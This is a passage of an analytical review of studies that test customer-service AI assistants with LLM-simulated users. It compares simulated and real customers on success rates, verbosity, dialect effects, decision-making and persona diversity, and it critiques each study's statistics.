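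To estimate the size of this effect roughly, suppose the tasks' true success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A task with $k$ successes in five runs then has an expected true rate of $(k+1)/7$.

| Successes in five simulated runs | Score used in the study | Expected rate if GPT-4o tried again | Rate with US participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 14% | 30.8% |
| 3 | 60% | 57% | 39.0% |

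Chance could account for nearly half of the gap on the hardest tasks, but very little of the gap at the 60% level. It matters more for the calibration error. Even if people succeeded exactly as often as simulated users on every task, this effect would produce an expected error of 8.6 points. With only three tasks per level, chance in which tasks were picked raises that to about 11. The result doesn't depend much on assuming an even spread, since a spread that matches GPT-4o's consistency in the original τ-bench results gives about 10. An error of 15.1 is therefore weaker evidence of a difference than it appears.

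The January 2026 version of the paper doesn't discuss this problem. It describes a second set of five runs, with a prompt that told the simulated user to be polite only once or twice. Eleven of the 18 tasks moved to a different difficulty level, which Seshadri and colleagues take as a sign that difficulty depends on the prompt. But under the even-spread assumption, about 11 would move even if the team repeated the runs with the original prompt. A fairer test would use one set of runs to sort the tasks and a new set to score the simulated users.

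The rest of the gap on the hardest tasks could be real. A single model tends to interpret an instruction the same way every time, so a misunderstanding in one run may recur in all five. Different people read and phrase things differently, and some of them may succeed. This would make people less predictable than simulated users on every task, so they would do better on the hardest tasks and worse on the easier ones.

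In the larger study, the three groups of participants had a calibration error of 0.081, or 8.1 points, when compared with one another. Some simulated users had errors close to that without behaving much like people. Qwen3-Next-80B, for example, had an error of 0.087 but a User-Sim Index of only 68.4. The errors for individual models are not very dependable because the paper gives two sets of them. GPT-5.1's error is 0.331 in the main table and 0.172 in the appendix, although DeepSeek-V3.1's User-Sim Index is 76.0 in both.

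### Who causes the failures

Simulated users may make a test easier because they are more helpful than people, volunteering information and staying calm when the assistant makes mistakes, or just because they are better at following the instructions that the answer key depends on. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap* stresses helpfulness, but the evidence from failed conversations points more to accuracy in following instructions.

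Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated users, matched for difficulty, and decided who was at fault.

| Failed conversations | Assistant at fault | User at fault | Both at fault | Other cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With simulated users | 48.9% | 40.0% | 2.2% | 8.9% |
| With people | 24.5% | 62.2% | 11.1% | 2.2% |

People misunderstood their instructions or carried out only part of them. A person playing Nora might forget the lamp, or accept brass because it looked nicer. The assistant would then fail even if it had behaved well. The samples were small, and the researchers knew what they were looking for, but the difference is large enough to take seriously.

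A newer experiment, *UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026), separates the effects of different kinds of user behaviour but includes no people. GPT-5.5 was always the assistant, on 375 tasks from the τ-bench family, and seven models played the user. A language model checked whether each simulated user had obeyed its instructions, which included waiting for the assistant to ask before giving details. Giving details too early was the most common violation, with 480 cases. Conversations with this fault succeeded 4 percentage points less often on average than those without it, though for some combinations of model and domain they succeeded more often. Straying from the goal was much rarer, with 134 cases, but lowered the success rate by about 52 points.

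This comparison is observational, so early disclosure may have been more common on harder tasks. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that simulated users inflate scores mainly by saying too much. Early disclosure does change what the test measures. In successful conversations, it saved the assistant about one tool call and a quarter of a question on average. An assistant that is bad at asking questions would therefore have less need to ask them, and the score would hardly change.

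### The choice of user model

An assistant's success rate with simulated users depends on which model plays the user. Seshadri and colleagues ran all 115 retail tasks with GPT-4o as the assistant and four user models. Success ranged from 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. With three runs per model, this difference is probably real, but the other two models fell in between and were hard to distinguish from the models with the closest scores.

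Later results show larger differences. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a report on training an open model, compares four assistants on τ²-bench under three user models. The table gives the range for retail tasks in each study.

| Source | Assistant | User models | Lowest retail success | Highest retail success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seshadri and colleagues | GPT-4o | 4 | 67.0% | 75.9% |
| Jain and Sandhu | GPT-5.5 | 7 | 58.8% | 88.6% |
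| *Rufus-Air* | GLM-4.5-Air | 3 | 57.0% | 80.7% |

Jain and Sandhu ran each task only once per user model, which widens the range of scores somewhat, but a 30-point gap on 114 tasks is too large to be due to chance. In the airline domain, the range was 28 points. The highest scores did not always come from the user models that followed their instructions most closely. Qwen3.6-35B broke its instructions in about a third of its retail conversations, and the assistant still succeeded in 86.0% of them.

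Assistants' rankings change less than their scores when a different model plays the user. In *Rufus-Air*, the four assistants ranked in the same order in telecom with all three user models. A developer can therefore compare two assistants tested with the same simulated user, but a published score means little unless the user model is named. How much simulated users overstate an assistant's performance also depends on the model. The 77.8% in the larger human study comes from the model that overstated performance the most, out of 31.

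### Dialect, age and country

Seshadri and colleagues studied whether simulated users represent some people better than others. In the United States, they recruited White participants who said they mostly used Standard American English and Black participants who said they mostly used African American Vernacular English (AAVE), a dialect with its own grammar and vocabulary.

| Age of US participants | Success, Standard American English | Success, AAVE | Calibration error (points), Standard American English | Calibration error (points), AAVE |
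|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ages | 50.6% | 39.4% | 11.7 | 20.3 |
| 18–34 | 49.2% | 41.0% | 13.0 | 18.9 |
| 35–54 | 52.2% | 39.9% | 11.3 | 21.6 |
| 55 and over | 52.1% | 33.4% | 14.5 | 20.5 |

The 11-point difference between the two American groups is the firmest result here. It doesn't depend on how the team sorted the tasks, and it persisted after adjustment for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. The odds of success were about 1.8 times as high for speakers of Standard American English as for AAVE speakers. The gap grew with age, from 8 points among the youngest participants to 19 among the oldest, but the oldest AAVE group had only 22 people. With participants aged 18–34 in India, Kenya and Nigeria, the assistant succeeded 46.2%, 43.5% and 43.7% of the time, with calibration errors of 18.9, 15.6 and 17.6 points. The differences between countries were not statistically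 significant.

It's less clear that dialect is the cause. The study can't separate dialect from race, or from any other difference between the two groups that the adjustment missed. The groups' messages were also similar on the surface, averaging 12.6 and 12.4 words, with polite phrases in 19.1% and 19.7%. But the assistant more often chose the right action and got the details wrong, such as the item or payment method, with AAVE speakers (39.0% of conversations) than with speakers of Standard American English (25.2%). Analyzing what participants wrote just before each of these mistakes would help explain the difference.

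The calibration errors add little to this, because the simulated success rate is 50% for every group, so a group that averages 39.4% must have an error of roughly 10 points or more. When Seshadri and colleagues also gave the simulated user a typical name and a home city, the error fell by 7.9 points for India, rose by 8.6 for Kenya and hardly changed for Nigeria. They sorted the tasks again each time, so changes of this size may be mostly noise.

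### What participants thought of the result

All of these success rates rely on τ-bench's binary reward, which is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. In the survey in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap*, participants said the assistant had completed their task in 70.6% of the conversations with a reward of 0. They considered 33% of those with a reward of 1 unsuccessful or only partly successful. Together with the overall success rate of 63.6%, these figures imply that the reward matched the participants' judgments in only about 53% of conversations. The statistical association between the two was weak, at 0.168 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

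The study concludes that the reward is almost unrelated to quality as people perceive it. Some of the disagreement arises because a correct assistant refuses when the policy forbids what the customer wants. The reward is then 1, but the customer may well answer that the task failed because of a policy. Of the conversations in which participants gave that answer, 81% had a reward of 1. These conversations seem to be among the 33%, and in them both the reward and the customer are right.

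The 70.6% is harder to interpret, because participants can be satisfied for reasons that shouldn't count towards the reward. They don't see the database, so someone playing Nora would report success if the assistant promised her a white lamp and ordered a brass one. She would also be happy if it broke the shop's policy in her favour, or if she had forgotten about the lamp and got her refund. In other cases the answer key is wrong, since the study used all the original airline tasks, including the faulty ones since dropped from Princeton's leaderboard. *GAUGE* (2026), which examines how well language-model judges rank customer-service agents, argues that approval doesn't track task success, so human ratings can't replace a correct answer key.

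Neither measure is fully accurate, which weakens the comparison between people and simulated users. The 63.6% and 77.8% figures measure only how often the database matched the answer key. A conversation counts as a failure when a person is content with a sensible alternative, but as a success when a simulated user insists on the exact item in its instructions. This could explain some of the apparent "easy mode", and to that extent customers would be served no worse than the simulation suggested. Finding out how much it explains would require reviewing the disputed conversations one by one.

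Models were also poor substitutes for people in answering the survey. GPT-5.1's ratings were 1.11 points higher than people's for the assistant's human-likeness, on a three-option scale, and 0.83 points higher for willingness to use it again, on a five-option scale. Its ratings of task success were slightly stricter than people's. The chat window showed participants some of the assistant's reasoning and tool calls, which several found wordy, and this may have made the assistant seem less human to them.

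### Participants were playing a part

The most important limit of both studies is that the participants were paid to pretend. None of them had a kettle to return or lost money if the refund went to the wrong card. That could explain some of their short messages, since a person who wants to finish a paid task has little reason to write "please". Someone with a real problem might be more careful, or much angrier.

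Role-playing also leads people to make mistakes that real customers can't. A participant may misread an instruction about which lamp to accept, but a customer who wants a black lamp doesn't need written instructions to know that. In Seshadri and colleagues' sample, users caused 62.2% of the failures in conversations with people, and an unknown share of those failures came from the written instructions. The instructions also remove difficulties that real customers may have, such as not knowing what they want, describing the wrong product, or bringing a problem that nobody planned for.

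Both studies also used only English and a single assistant for the human conversations. The larger one repeated part of its simulation with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the assistant, and the ranking of five simulated users stayed nearly the same, but the human conversations used for comparison were still with GPT-5.2. People might well write differently to an assistant that asks fewer questions or makes fewer mistakes. Giving people and models the same instructions is a good way to isolate how they carry them out, but only conversations with real customers can show whether those instructions resemble what customers bring to a shop.

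## What happens when simulation is checked against real customers

Unlike paid participants, real customers choose their own goals and can abandon them. If the exchange becomes tedious, Nora can close the chat and keep the green lamp. *Beyond Turing* (2019) notes that paid workers finish the task but don't insist on a particular outcome, even when their scenario specifies one. Studies with role-playing participants therefore can't measure how much customers want something, or when they stop wanting it.

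In *Comparing Spoken Dialog Corpora Collected with Recruited Subjects versus Real Users*, Ai, Raux and colleagues (2007) compared calls to a telephone service for bus times in Pittsburgh, 102 by recruited participants and 200 by the public. The system completed 80.7% of the participants' calls and 67% of the public's, although one of the three tasks assigned to participants required a change of bus, which the system wasn't built to handle. The public interrupted more, asked for help more often and gave up sooner.

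The choice of callers can also change which system looks best. In *Spoken Dialog Challenge 2010* (Black, Burger and colleagues, 2011), speech researchers tried several systems for the same bus service, and three of them then took calls from the public. One system completed 89.4% of the researchers' calls, while a rival completed 74.6%. With the public, the first system fell to 64.6% and the rival came first with 71.9%. Black and colleagues attribute much of this to speech recognition, which got worse for both systems but more so for the early leader. A text chat has no speech recogniser, so that cause won't recur, but other features of an assistant may also matter only to real customers. A real caller's goal can also lapse during the call, and the scoring counted it as a failure when someone hung up because the bus had arrived.

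### Snowglobe and the plain prompt

*Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) compares simulated and real users of a tool-using agent at Nubank, a bank with more than 100 million customers. The agent answers questions about card deliveries in Brazil and can order a replacement card. Two of the sixteen authors are from Guardrails AI, which makes Snowglobe, the simulator used in the study, so they have an interest in the result.

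Snowglobe starts with a description of the agent and the definitions of its tools. Language models use these to work out what customers might ask for, who they are, what data they would have and which conversations would use each tool. A developer can add a prompt that limits the run to certain situations, or provide past conversations from which Snowglobe extracts common requests and ways of writing. For each simulated customer, it then prepares a partial set of starting facts and a plan for how those facts should change during the conversation.

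The tools have no database behind them, so when the agent calls one that reads or changes customer records, the persona agent handling that conversation writes a result in the right format. In Nora's shop, the model that asks for a black lamp would also decide whether black is in stock. This helps keep the customer's story consistent with the records, but it gives the persona agent information that no real customer has.

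The study's baseline is simpler, with one GPT-5.6 Sol call playing the customer and another inventing the tool results. The customer's prompt includes a name, a city, a problem and a tone, and asks for short, informal messages in Brazilian Portuguese with occasional typing errors. According to the prompt, the customer doesn't know the agent's internal tools or policies "beyond what is listed below", but the prompt then lists the tools and the product's requirements. A plain prompt without this information might produce a better simulated customer, so the baseline is fairly weak.

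### Four comparisons with real chats

For each of four versions of the card delivery agent, Alcobaça and colleagues took 1,000 production conversations and generated 250 with Snowglobe. They first compared how much the real and simulated customers wrote.

| Customer's side of the conversation | Real | Snowglobe |
|---|---|---|
| Median number of words | 19 | 111 |
| At most 50 words | 89.0% | 22.4% |
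| At least 200 words | 0.1% | 14.9% |
| Median number of turns | 3 | 6 |
| At most two turns | 36.8% | 16.4% |
| At least eight turns | 10.6% | 25.2% |

The simulated customers wrote nearly six times as much as real customers. They were limited to eight turns, and a quarter of them reached that limit, so the gap would probably be wider without it. In 24.3% of real conversations, the customer took only one turn. Those customers may have received their answer at once or given up, and the study doesn't distinguish between the two.

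The second comparison used embeddings of whole conversations. For every version, the average simulated conversation was closer to the average real one than either was to a set of real chats on other subjects. This test is easy to pass, because any conversation about a missing card should resemble others about missing cards, and the plain prompt passed it too. By one measure of distance, Snowglobe's conversations were closer to the real ones than the plain prompt's were for two versions, tied for one and farther away for one.

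The third comparison matters most for choosing between versions. Five LLM judges looked for specific failures, such as mishandling a card replacement or leaving the request unresolved. The table gives the average failure rate over the five judges.

| Conversations | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 | Version 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 40.8% | 43.7% | 36.3% | 29.7% |
| Snowglobe | 33.1% | 55.6% | 33.8% | 30.3% |
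| Plain prompt | 45.3% | 43.2% | 37.9% | 45.7% |

Snowglobe correctly placed version 4 first and version 2 last, but it put versions 1 and 3 in the wrong order. Its scores for those two are too close to separate, while the 4.5-point difference with real customers is clear. The plain prompt did much worse, ranking version 4 last even though it was the best with real customers.

Four versions are too few to establish that Snowglobe ranks agents reliably. They can be ordered in 24 ways, so a random ranking would be perfect one time in 24. Four of those orders are at least as close to the real one as Snowglobe's, so a random ranking would do at least as well one time in six. Alcobaça and colleagues describe the correlation between the scores (0.74) as high, but four pairs of unrelated, normally distributed scores would have a correlation at least that high about 13% of the time. They also resampled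 the conversations and found version 4 first in 97% of the samples. Its first place is therefore unlikely to be due to the particular conversations that were simulated, but the test still covers only four versions.

The judges make mistakes. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper from Nubank, reports that four judges agreed with experts on 73% to 89% of test cases. If long conversations cause judging errors that short ones don't, some of the difference between simulated and real scores comes from the judge.

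In the last comparison, seven experts read 100 conversations with version 4, half real and half from Snowglobe, with the tool calls removed. With middling confidence, they recognised 42 of the 50 real conversations and 35 of the 50 simulated ones, so they were right 77% of the time, far above chance. A rule based on length alone might have done better. Across all four versions, calling a conversation real if the customer wrote at most 50 words correctly classifies 89.0% of the real conversations and 77.6% of the simulated ones, an average of 83%.

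### The live tests

Nubank then used simulation to develop a broader agent for managing cards. Of five candidates, the team chose the one with the lowest rate of unnecessary transfers to human staff in simulated conversations (16.0%, compared with 22.4% to 34.0% for the others). The team compared it with the card delivery agent in an A/B test, which assigns customers to two versions at random. In a later A/B test, the team replaced the agent's model, GPT-5.2, with Qwen3.5-122B, an open model chosen after more than 16,000 simulated conversations with 29 configurations.

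| Live change | Satisfaction score | Self-service rate |
|---|---|---|
| Card management agent instead of card delivery agent | +36.69 points (32.81 to 40.57) | +4.90 points (4.08 to 5.71) |
| Qwen3.5-122B instead of GPT-5.2 | −1.21 points (−3.97 to 1.55) | +8.82 points (7.95 to 9.69) |

The brackets show 95% confidence intervals. The satisfaction score is a net promoter score, which is the share of enthusiasts minus the share of critics among customers asked right after the chat how likely they are to recommend the service. The self-service rate is the share of requests settled without a human. Gupta and colleagues point out that a company can raise its satisfaction score at the expense of its self-service rate by sending difficult or angry customers to its staff. That can't explain the first result, because both measures rose.

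These are large gains for real customers, but it's harder to say how much simulation contributed. The first test compares a new agent with an older one that had a narrower job, so the gain includes the effects of everything else that changed between them. Gupta and colleagues report almost the same gain for the card management agent (38.3 and 4.8 points), apparently from the same launch, and credit it to a whole method of building judges and revising prompts, of which simulation is only one possible part.

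The second result doesn't cleanly test a prediction either. In simulation, Qwen did better than GPT-5.2 at completing conversations (22.6% failures against 37.6%) but much worse at retrieving the right information (35.2% against 2.4%). The team revised the prompt to fix this weakness before the live test. Simulation was useful for finding the problem, but real customers used a different version of the agent from the one these figures describe.

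Nubank also launched only the candidates it had chosen. These did well in the live tests, but the rejected ones might have done just as well. If all five card management agents were much better than the old one, picking one at random would also have produced a large gain. To test the screening, a company would have to give some customers a rejected candidate, perhaps one that scored poorly in simulation but seemed safe.

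*Can AI Agents Simulate A/B Test Outcomes?* (Hut and Masoero, 2026) avoided this problem by simulating 67 past A/B tests of marketing banners, split roughly equally among banners that had helped, harmed or made no clear difference. The simulated customers, each matched to a real one, got the direction of the effect right in 70% of the tests, compared with 57% for always predicting an improvement. Repeating the real experiments would have given the same direction only about 69% of the time, so the real results were too noisy to show whether the simulation could predict the direction. When the simulation was used to sort the banners into good, bad and unclear, it matched the real results 41% of the time, against 33% for guessing. The simulated customers also overreacted, so the predicted effects were much too large.

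Results from banner tests may not apply to service agents, because clicking on a banner isn't a conversation and a broken agent may be easier to spot than a dull banner. *Data-Driven Persona-Conditioned Agents for A/B Test Simulation* (2026) found that simulated shoppers were most reliable when the true effect was large and least reliable when it was near zero. Nubank's changes were large, so its success is weak evidence that simulation could choose between two nearly equal agents.

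Some benefits of simulation don't depend on realistic customers. Nubank's simulations exposed failed tool calls and a model server that lacked the component for reading tool calls. Almost any simulated customer who asked about a card would have revealed these faults. A batch of 100 conversations took less than ten minutes, and the team could fix the faults before real customers saw them.

### Customers who decide not to buy

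In *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, Chen (2026) studied 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and parents using a Chinese matchmaking service for their adult children. These parents had less reason to stay in the chat than a customer with a missing card, and 793 of the conversations were followed by a verified payment. The paper introduces the term "decision fidelity" for whether simulated customers move toward or away from a decision as real customers do, which is distinct from whether they write like real customers.

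Chen stopped each real conversation at about 30%, 60% and 90% of the customer's turns, gave a model the history up to that point and the parent's profile, and had it write the customer's next message. A second model sorted the real and simulated messages each into one of five states, scored from 0 to 4: resisting, exploring, engaging, considering and deciding. Both messages follow the same history, so any difference between them can't come from the assistant behaving differently with simulated customers. The main experiment covered 374 conversations, about half of which ended in a payment.

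| State of the next message | Non-buyers, real | Non-buyers, simulated | Buyers, real | Buyers, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resisting | 25.1% | 13.5% | 16.0% | 13.6% |
| Considering | 21.9% | 40.1% | 33.7% | 46.6% |

Simulated non-buyers showed almost half less resistance than real ones and nearly twice as much deliberation. Where a real parent wrote "Busy", the model asked "How much?" The deciding state accounted for 4.3% of non-buyers' messages in both the real and simulated conversations, so the model didn't invent purchases. On the five-state scale, the simulated messages were on average 0.40 too high for non-buyers and 0.09 too high for buyers. A simulator based on DeepSeek gave almost the same figures.

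Chen's conclusion that the model reproduces buyers almost exactly is based on an average in which opposite errors cancel. Simulated buyers were too keen early in the conversation (by 0.20) and in the middle (by 0.28), then too hesitant near the end (by 0.20).

Chen tried to correct this by adding a prompt that allowed the simulated customer to be impatient, stall, change the subject or not answer. The error for non-buyers fell from 0.40 to 0.10, but buyers became too reluctant, with an error of −0.19. The gap between the two groups' errors hardly changed, from 0.30 to 0.29. In Chen's view, the prompt made the model act uninterested but didn't help it distinguish which customers should be uninterested.

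That conclusion goes further than the evidence, because even a perfect simulator would show a gap. If two parents have identical histories, one might reply "Busy", which scores 0, and never pay, while the other replies "How much?", which scores 3, and pays. A perfect simulator is given only the history, so it would write each reply half the time and average 1.5. It would therefore seem 1.5 points too keen for the non-buyer and 1.5 points too reluctant for the buyer, despite making no error. The gap exists because Chen grouped the conversations by an outcome that nobody could know when the message was written.

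The prompt that allowed disengagement produced this pattern, with errors in opposite directions for buyers and non-buyers. Weighting the two groups by their numbers in the full data (1,997 non-buyers and 793 buyers) gives an average error of only about 0.02, so the prompt may have worked better than the paper says. But a model that disengaged at random, regardless of the conversation history, could also get the average right. A fairer test would group the conversations by what the customer had already said and check whether the model resists more after a history of short, cold replies.

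The finding about the ordinary prompt still holds despite this objection. When messages are weighted the same way, real customers resisted in about 22.5% of them and simulated customers in 13.5%. The simulated rates were also nearly identical for future buyers and non-buyers, even though some of the real histories must have contained signs of reluctance. The labels came from a language model and people haven't checked them, so some doubt remains, but a judge from another model family found the same pattern.

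Simulated customers reacted more strongly to sales pressure than real ones, and this difference doesn't depend on grouping by outcome either. After a sales pitch, 75.2% of simulated messages and 45.3% of real ones were in the considering state. After a neutral question, the figures were 4.7% and 3.5%. Tuning an agent on these simulated customers would teach it to pitch more.

Despite the paper's title, the experiment never tests whether a simulated customer would leave the chat. It stops conversations only where the real customer replied, and it always asks the model for a message. The five states don't include silence, which is the most common way to leave.

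### From sales to service

The size of these effects probably doesn't carry over to Nora's refund. She already wants the refund, while the matchmaking agent was trying to make customers want to pay. A customer's refusal is also a normal outcome in a sales chat, whereas most service tests assume the customer wants the request completed.

Service conversations do contain decisions, though. The shop might offer Nora store credit instead of a refund, or the brass lamp for $6 more. One Nubank agent helps customers with overdue loans choose a repayment plan. In the paper by Gupta and colleagues, its satisfaction score was 23.6 points below that of human staff, the largest gap among five agents. A simulated customer who tends to consider every offer would make such an agent look more persuasive than it is.

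The more general concern is that simulated users are too patient. Suppose one version of the shop's assistant asks Nora five questions before it does anything, and another asks two. A simulated Nora answers all five, so both versions pass. Some real customers would leave the first version, so simulation would overrate it and hide the advantage of the second. Nubank's long simulated conversations are consistent with this problem, but nobody has yet repeated Chen's experiment with refunds or deliveries. Doing so would require a record of which customers left unsatisfied, and it's unclear from a chat that stops why the customer left.

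### Shared errors and comparisons

Developers often accept that simulated scores are wrong but hope that comparisons between two versions are still right. As with user errors, that holds only if the simulation distorts both versions' scores by about the same amount. The assistant that asks five questions and the one that asks two don't meet that condition.

*Wrong Together* (Zerhoudi, 2026) measured how much error cancels in a simpler setting, opinion surveys. Six language models answered 60 questions as people from 12 countries, and the paper compared their answers with real survey results. All six models shared 58% of the variance in their errors. 65% of this shared part was the same in every country, so it cancelled in comparisons between two countries.

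To see what that buys, let the errors in two scores have the same variance $\sigma^2$ and a correlation of $\rho$. The error in the difference between the scores then has variance

$$2\sigma^2(1-\rho)$$

This is smaller than $\sigma^2$ only if $\rho$ is above one half. Below that, subtracting one score from the other makes the error larger. For the average of the six models, the correlation between countries is roughly 0.65, so subtracting should multiply the typical error by about $\sqrt{0.7}$, or 0.84. Zerhoudi found nearly the same reduction, with an average error of 19.9 percentage points for a single country's answers and 16.6 for differences between countries.

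Comparisons were therefore more accurate, but still often inaccurate by a wide margin. The data were clear enough to judge about half of them, and 63.7% of those were off by more than 10 points.

A rough version of the same check on Nubank's figures gives a less favourable result. Snowglobe's failure rates for the four agents were off by 5.7 points on average, but the six differences between agents were off by 10.3. Versions 1 and 2, for example, were 2.9 points apart with real customers and 22.5 apart in simulation. Snowglobe overestimated the failure rates of some versions and underestimated others, so subtracting one rate from another increased the average error. The plain prompt was also off by 5.7 points for single versions, but by only 8.7 for differences. Snowglobe was better than the plain prompt at finding the best version, but not at estimating how much better that version was.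 Four agents is a small sample, but in this case a developer had no reason to trust the differences more than the failure rates themselves.

Running several simulators doesn't reveal an error that they all share. In Zerhoudi's study, disagreement among the models was a useful warning, especially for comparisons. But after the 20% of comparisons with the most disagreement were removed, 54.8% of the rest were still wrong, down from 63.7% before. The study also estimated the shared error from seven countries and subtracted it from the answers for the other five, which reduced the average error there from 19.4 to 12.9 points. Disagreement among the models didn't change, because the correction moved all of their answers by the same amount.

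The two simulators in Chen's study may be an example of shared bias in simulated conversation. Claude overstated non-buyers' interest by 0.40 and DeepSeek by 0.43, so a developer who compared only the two would have been reassured by their agreement. Training models to be helpful may well make them less likely to simulate a customer losing interest.

Surveys involve no assistant whose behaviour can change the error, and Zerhoudi says that whether errors cancel out in interactive tasks has to be tested separately. A developer can test this on a few earlier versions of an assistant that have already served customers. If the simulation is wrong by a similar amount for all of them, subtracting that amount should make the next version's simulated score more accurate. Nubank's four errors ranged from 7.7 points too low to 11.9 too high, so no single correction would have helped.

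## How varied simulated users are and how difficult behaviour is added

The simulated customers in a test can each look plausible but all behave alike. The test then covers only a few of the ways real customers behave, however many conversations the developer runs.

A developer can vary a simulated user's task, wording or conduct. Nora might return a kettle in one conversation and cancel an order in another. She might write "I'd like to return my kettle" or "kettle return pls". She might give her postcode when asked, wander off the subject, or lose patience at the third question. *AgentWorld* (2026) notes that most testing tools vary the task, although a request to transfer $50 to a friend leads to a very different conversation if the customer is impatient.

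A persona is supposed to change how a model acts, but it may change only the model's wording. *AgentPersonaBench* (2026) tests for this by giving a model a full persona with a particular trait, then an everyday errand that calls for the trait without mentioning it. The model passes if it acts according to the trait.

### Why a thousand personas can sound alike

*The Chameleon's Limit* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models 1,144 personas, each with 26 attributes such as age, country, politics and hobbies. Each persona wrote three self-introductions. In seven of the eight models, most of the variation in writing style was between introductions by the same persona, and differences between personas accounted for 17% to 41%.

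The personas also answered a 44-question personality test, which let Xiao and colleagues compare them with 2,058 real people. One of their measures is coverage, the share of real people who have a simulated user nearby:

$$\text{Coverage}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[d_j\le r_j\big]$$

Here $N$ is the number of people, $d_j$ is the distance from person $j$'s answers to those of the nearest simulated user, and $r_j$ is the distance to that person's $k$-th nearest human neighbour. Coverage ranged from 0.06 to 0.80 across models. Even the model with 0.80 coverage produced answers that varied along only about half as many independent dimensions as people's did, so a model can have high coverage and still lack variety.

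Raising the number of personas from 50 to 1,100 barely helped, and the simulated population stayed far short of the human one. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to the model keeping only the few attributes with the strongest stereotypes. Two other papers have findings that fit this explanation. *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (2026) found that personas behaved more alike when they were more detailed, and *More Is Not More* (2026) found that making personas deeper soon stopped adding to the variety of opinions.

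Another of Xiao and colleagues' findings is less well supported. They report that the models most faithful to their personas produce a polarised population, because personas with high and low levels of a trait differ by more than six standard deviations, and psychologists call a difference of two "huge". But that threshold comes from comparing groups such as men and women, who are not chosen for their level of the trait. If a trait follows a normal distribution, sorting real people into thirds by that trait would already put the top and bottom thirds about four standard deviations apart.

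### What 24 simulators miss and invent

*Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, May 2026) compared how real and simulated users behave in conversation, rather than relying on a personality test. It used 5,000 coding and 5,000 writing conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chats with ChatGPT. A model extracted the user's goal from each conversation, and 24 simulators pursued the same goals with a new assistant. None of the conversations involved customer service.

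A language model then described the user's behaviour in every conversation, including how they made requests, responded and gave background, their writing style, and the purpose of each message (informing, asking, agreeing and so on). The program turned the descriptions into embeddings and sorted them into 500 clusters. To check the clusters, 15 people read sets of three descriptions, two from one cluster and one from another, and picked the odd one out 86.7% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from guessing.

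If $P(c)$ is the share of real conversations in cluster $c$ and $Q(c)$ the share of simulated ones, the Kullback–Leibler divergence

$$\text{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_c P(c)\log\frac{P(c)}{Q(c)}$$

is large when the simulator rarely does what people often do. Swapping $P$ and $Q$ gives a figure that is large when the simulator often does what people rarely do. The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JS) catches both faults by comparing each distribution with their average, $M=\tfrac12(P+Q)$:

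$$\text{JS}=\tfrac12\,\text{KL}(P\,\|\,M)+\tfrac12\,\text{KL}(Q\,\|\,M)$$

With these definitions, JS can't exceed a quarter of the sum of the two KL figures, but the published JS values are about half of that sum. The smoothing that Mehri and colleagues apply to avoid dividing by zero probably explains the mismatch. The table therefore includes only JS, which is 0 for identical distributions and about 0.69 for distributions that don't overlap.

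| Compared with real users | JS, coding | JS, writing |
|---|---|---|
| Other real users with similar goals | 0.028 | 0.020 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.246 | 0.466 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.248 | 0.479 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, mixed | 0.226 | 0.459 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.297 | 0.545 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.427 | 0.613 |
| Gemma 4 31B and Claude Haiku 4.5, mixed | 0.346 | 0.572 |

The gap between the two sets of real users is about what chance would produce with this many clusters, so the simulators' gaps are large by comparison. But some of the difference between simulated and real users may come from the assistants they talked to. The real users talked to older versions of ChatGPT and the simulated users to Qwen3.5-122B, and people presumably complain more when they get worse answers.

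In the coding conversations, Gemini 3.1 Pro reproduced users who ask for alternatives, reject a proposed solution or point out an error, but it missed those who write tersely, give orders and treat the exchange as a transaction. It also invented enthusiasm, gratitude, greetings and farewells. Nora, a person of few words, is a kind of user this simulator produces too rarely by default.

Many of the simulators also resembled one another, especially those from the same family. JS was below 0.10 in 30% of comparisons between two simulators, so swapping one for another may add little variety. Mixing two at random can help if they have different faults. A mixture's JS is never higher than the average of its two parts, so a mixture is worth using only if its JS is lower than that of the better simulator alone. Mixing Gemini 3.1 Pro with GPT-5.4 lowers JS by 8% on coding and less than 2% on writing,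 compared with the better of the two. Mixing Gemma with Claude Haiku doesn't improve on Gemma, so a developer would do better to use Gemma alone.

### Whether the variety changes the result

Testers may care less about how simulated users differ than about whether those differences affect the assistant. In *PersonaChatBench*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) gave the same tasks to simulated users with different personas and compared the assistants' success rates. On 132 customer-service tasks, GPT-6 Astra succeeded 94.7% of the time with customers who doubted themselves and 72.0% with customers who asked for reasons. Requests for reasons sometimes led assistants to escalate unnecessarily. In one case, 17 of the 20 assistants correctly restored a customer's service but then transferred the customer to a manager, although the policy required them to close the case.

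Astra's 23-point gap is one of the largest in the study. Averaged over all 20 assistants, the best and worst conditions were 9.0 points apart in customer service and 1.6 in mathematics. Seshadri and colleagues found a difference of up to 9 points when they changed only the model that played the user. The size of the gap does not measure how realistic the simulated users are. An unrealistic persona may produce a large gap, and a small gap may mean either that the assistant copes with everyone or that the personas all behave alike.

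### Four kinds of uncooperative customer

Ordinary simulated users are too agreeable, so researchers have tried to add difficult behaviour. *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents* (Shim, Song and colleagues, 2025) draws four kinds of such behaviour from marketing research and real chat logs. A separate record tracks what the simulated user has told the assistant, and the user can't end the conversation until it has given every necessary fact. For example, if a message breaks off before the postcode, the record marks the postcode as unsent so that the user gives it later.

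Five assistants were tested on τ-bench and on MultiWOZ, a set of travel and restaurant bookings. The table shows the average relative fall in success compared with a cooperative user.

| Behaviour | How the simulator produces it | Fall, MultiWOZ | Fall, τ-bench | Typical effect on the assistant |
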